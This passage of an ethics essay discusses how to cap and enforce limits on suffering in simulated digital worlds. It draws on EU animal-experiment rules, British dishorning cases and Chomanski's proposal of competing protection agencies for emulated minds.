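The research world is the hardest case for a cap, because 100,000 people would die if the study were forbidden. The community should first try to reduce the suffering. If virtual pain relief could lower it from 9 to 5 without spoiling the results, the study would be within the cap. The combined floor would then permit it if nothing gentler worked and saving those lives was a qualifying good. If pain relief would ruin the study, the enforcer has to choose between sparing the villagers and saving the patients.

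The floor could allow exceptions like the EU's, with a time limit and a decision by somebody outside the community. But the EU's exception is for experiments on animals. Butlin and Lappas advise researchers to ask whether a system's rights are likely to be more like a human's or an animal's, and the answer could determine whether an exception is available. If the villagers have minds like ours, infecting them would be like infecting human patients, so there should be no exception, and the community will have to find another way to save lives. Someone who thinks only the total amount of suffering matters will find this unacceptable, and the pure necessity test suits that view better.

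Mild, pointless suffering, such as the buzzing or a headache, adds up to a great deal across a billion people, but most existing laws would not cover it. The Queen's Bench Division was concerned with substantial pain, and the EU Directive excludes anything less painful than the insertion of a needle. The Directive does take duration into account, by classing long-lasting mild pain as moderate.

An enforcer can't investigate every minor nuisance, such as a squeaky door, in a world of a billion people. It could instead require creators to remove a nuisance once somebody reports it, if they can do so at a reasonable cost, and reserve detailed reviews for more severe suffering. The combined floor would then be much less burdensome. It would still be the strictest of the three, because a world has to satisfy both the cap and the necessity test, and it would leave communities that value hardship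 the least room to experiment. A very low cap would suit them poorly, but with a cap of 6 they could still have storms, exhausting work and failed harvests, provided they could explain why they needed them.

### What a cap should count

A limit on how long pain may last has to be measured in the inhabitants' own time, as review dates are. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and argue that the time a mind experiences is the right measure of what it gains from a longer life. Experienced time must then also be the right measure of what a mind loses to pain.

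The scale may also need to go beyond 10. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds might be capable of bliss or misery far outside human experience, so creators couldn't defend a new kind of agony by saying that no human scale includes it. They also suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce within moments, while no single meal can gain it as much. Designers of a new mind don't have to preserve that imbalance.

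A cap on each person's suffering does not limit how many people suffer. If creators copied a hungry villager a million times, there would be a million hungry villagers, none suffering more than the cap allows. The necessity test therefore has to cover the number of people too, and creators would have to show why they needed so many. The EU Directive has similar rules for animals, with severity limits that apply to each animal and a separate duty to use as few as possible.

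### One enforcer or many

Authorities that apply the same idea can reach different results, as judges did on dishorning. Irish judges condemned the practice in one case and accepted it in another a year later, and Scottish judges also accepted it. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, a Norfolk MP complained in 1891 that *Ford v. Wiley* had seriously affected farmers in the county, while Irish and Scottish judges considered dishorning legal. He wanted the government to make the law uniform, presumably by allowing dishorning everywhere.

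The EU has similar difficulties despite its common Directive. A European Parliament summary reports that countries still evaluate projects differently. UEVP's *Analysis report from the European Commission on the implementation of the directive* reports that penalties also vary considerably.

Chomanski argues in *Science and Engineering Ethics* that emulated minds, or "sims", would be safer with many competing protectors than with a central authority. The argument starts from their vulnerability. A person is extremely vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and can't stop the other from withholding it. Sims would depend on their creators in this way for everything, perhaps for their whole lives.

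To show why this matters, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a man called Balthasar grow a frozen embryo into a child. The child will have an indestructible device in its body that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone were perfectly just, because he would never misuse the device, but accepting would be terrible if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is permissible to create someone so vulnerable depends on what institutions would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

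Officials are no more perfect than Balthasar. Chomanski worries that people who want to create sims would gain influence over any licensing body. There is little good evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants, and several studies have found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Voters could in principle hold officials to account, but few would take the trouble to find out how sims were doing.

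Chomanski suggests that sims who earn money could pay protection agencies to defend them. An agency that neglected its clients would lose them to a rival. Agencies would also have a financial reason to look for abuse, because every badly treated sim would be a potential customer. Sims might also choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

This could work for sims who have jobs and contacts in the outside world. It would do much less for the inhabitants of a famine world, whose creators control everything they earn and could refuse to connect them to an agency. Chomanski admits the scheme would probably fail for animal-like minds, which can't sign contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. But people who earned money from abuse cases would have a reason to want more abuse.

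Chomanski also mentions, in a footnote, that jurisdictions might compete to attract research by weakening their definition of abuse, and isn't sure how to prevent it. This risk is probably the strongest argument for a single enforcer. Creators can copy a digital world to another country's computers in an afternoon, which a farmer can't do with a farm. If even one jurisdiction didn't enforce the floor, most of the worst worlds might end up there. Sims who had a choice would avoid that jurisdiction, but those in the worst worlds are the least likely to have one.

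A single enforcer has dangers of its own. If it wrongly decided that a certain kind of mind couldn't suffer, no such mind would be protected anywhere, whereas among a hundred enforcers, some would probably get the answer right. It might need to monitor everyone's computers to find the worlds people run on them, which would threaten privacy and give it enormous power. A superintelligent enforcer might be less ignorant than human officials and harder to bribe, but if its aims were wrong, perhaps nobody could correct it.

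Several bodies can share the work. In the EU, the Directive sets a minimum, national authorities evaluate experiments and inspect laboratories, and the Commission must review any exception to the limit on severe, lasting pain. The Directive also let countries keep stricter rules they already had. A floor for digital worlds could likewise have one minimum standard and one body with the power to stop serious violations, while competing inspectors looked for them. The inspectors' pay shouldn't depend on how much suffering they find.

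Communities could still run their worlds in very different ways above the floor, and this variety would help the enforcer see which hardships are avoidable. The judges in *Ford v. Wiley* knew that farmers could manage without sawing off horns because so many farmers already did.

Outsiders should also be able to check the enforcer's work. In Sweden, each committee that reviews animal experiments has a lawyer as chair, another as vice-chair, and twelve other members, half from the research world and half from the public. Anyone can see its records on request, which is how Jörgensen and colleagues discovered that committees had approved experiments without a description of the harm.
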